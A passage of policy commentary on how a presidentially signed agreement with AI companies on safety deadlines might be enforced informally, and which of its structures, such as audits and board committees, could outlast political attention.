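The agreement has no formal penalties, but the president can still punish a company that embarrasses him, for instance by restricting exports of its models, as his administration did to Anthropic. A company that abandoned the agreement, which he signed in person, might expect less sympathy the next time it needed approval. This informal pressure is probably one reason the companies agreed on deadlines so quickly, and it lasts only as long as he cares about the agreement.

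The Biden administration's voluntary commitments are the obvious precedent. Trump left them in place, but he had no reason to check whether companies were keeping promises they had made to his predecessor. A new president will take office in January 2029, but attention could fade much earlier. This administration created the Super Intelligence Force, and no law requires it to follow up on the dates it set.

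Some of the structure would probably remain after attention fades. A company that has formed an internal team and a board committee may find them useful enough to keep, and insurers or large customers may start asking for audit reports. Under California's law, a company that had written an outside audit into its framework would have to continue the audits or publicly change the text. Signatories could copy the commitments into their frameworks now with little effort, and a state attorney general would then have a reason to keep asking about them after the White House had stopped.
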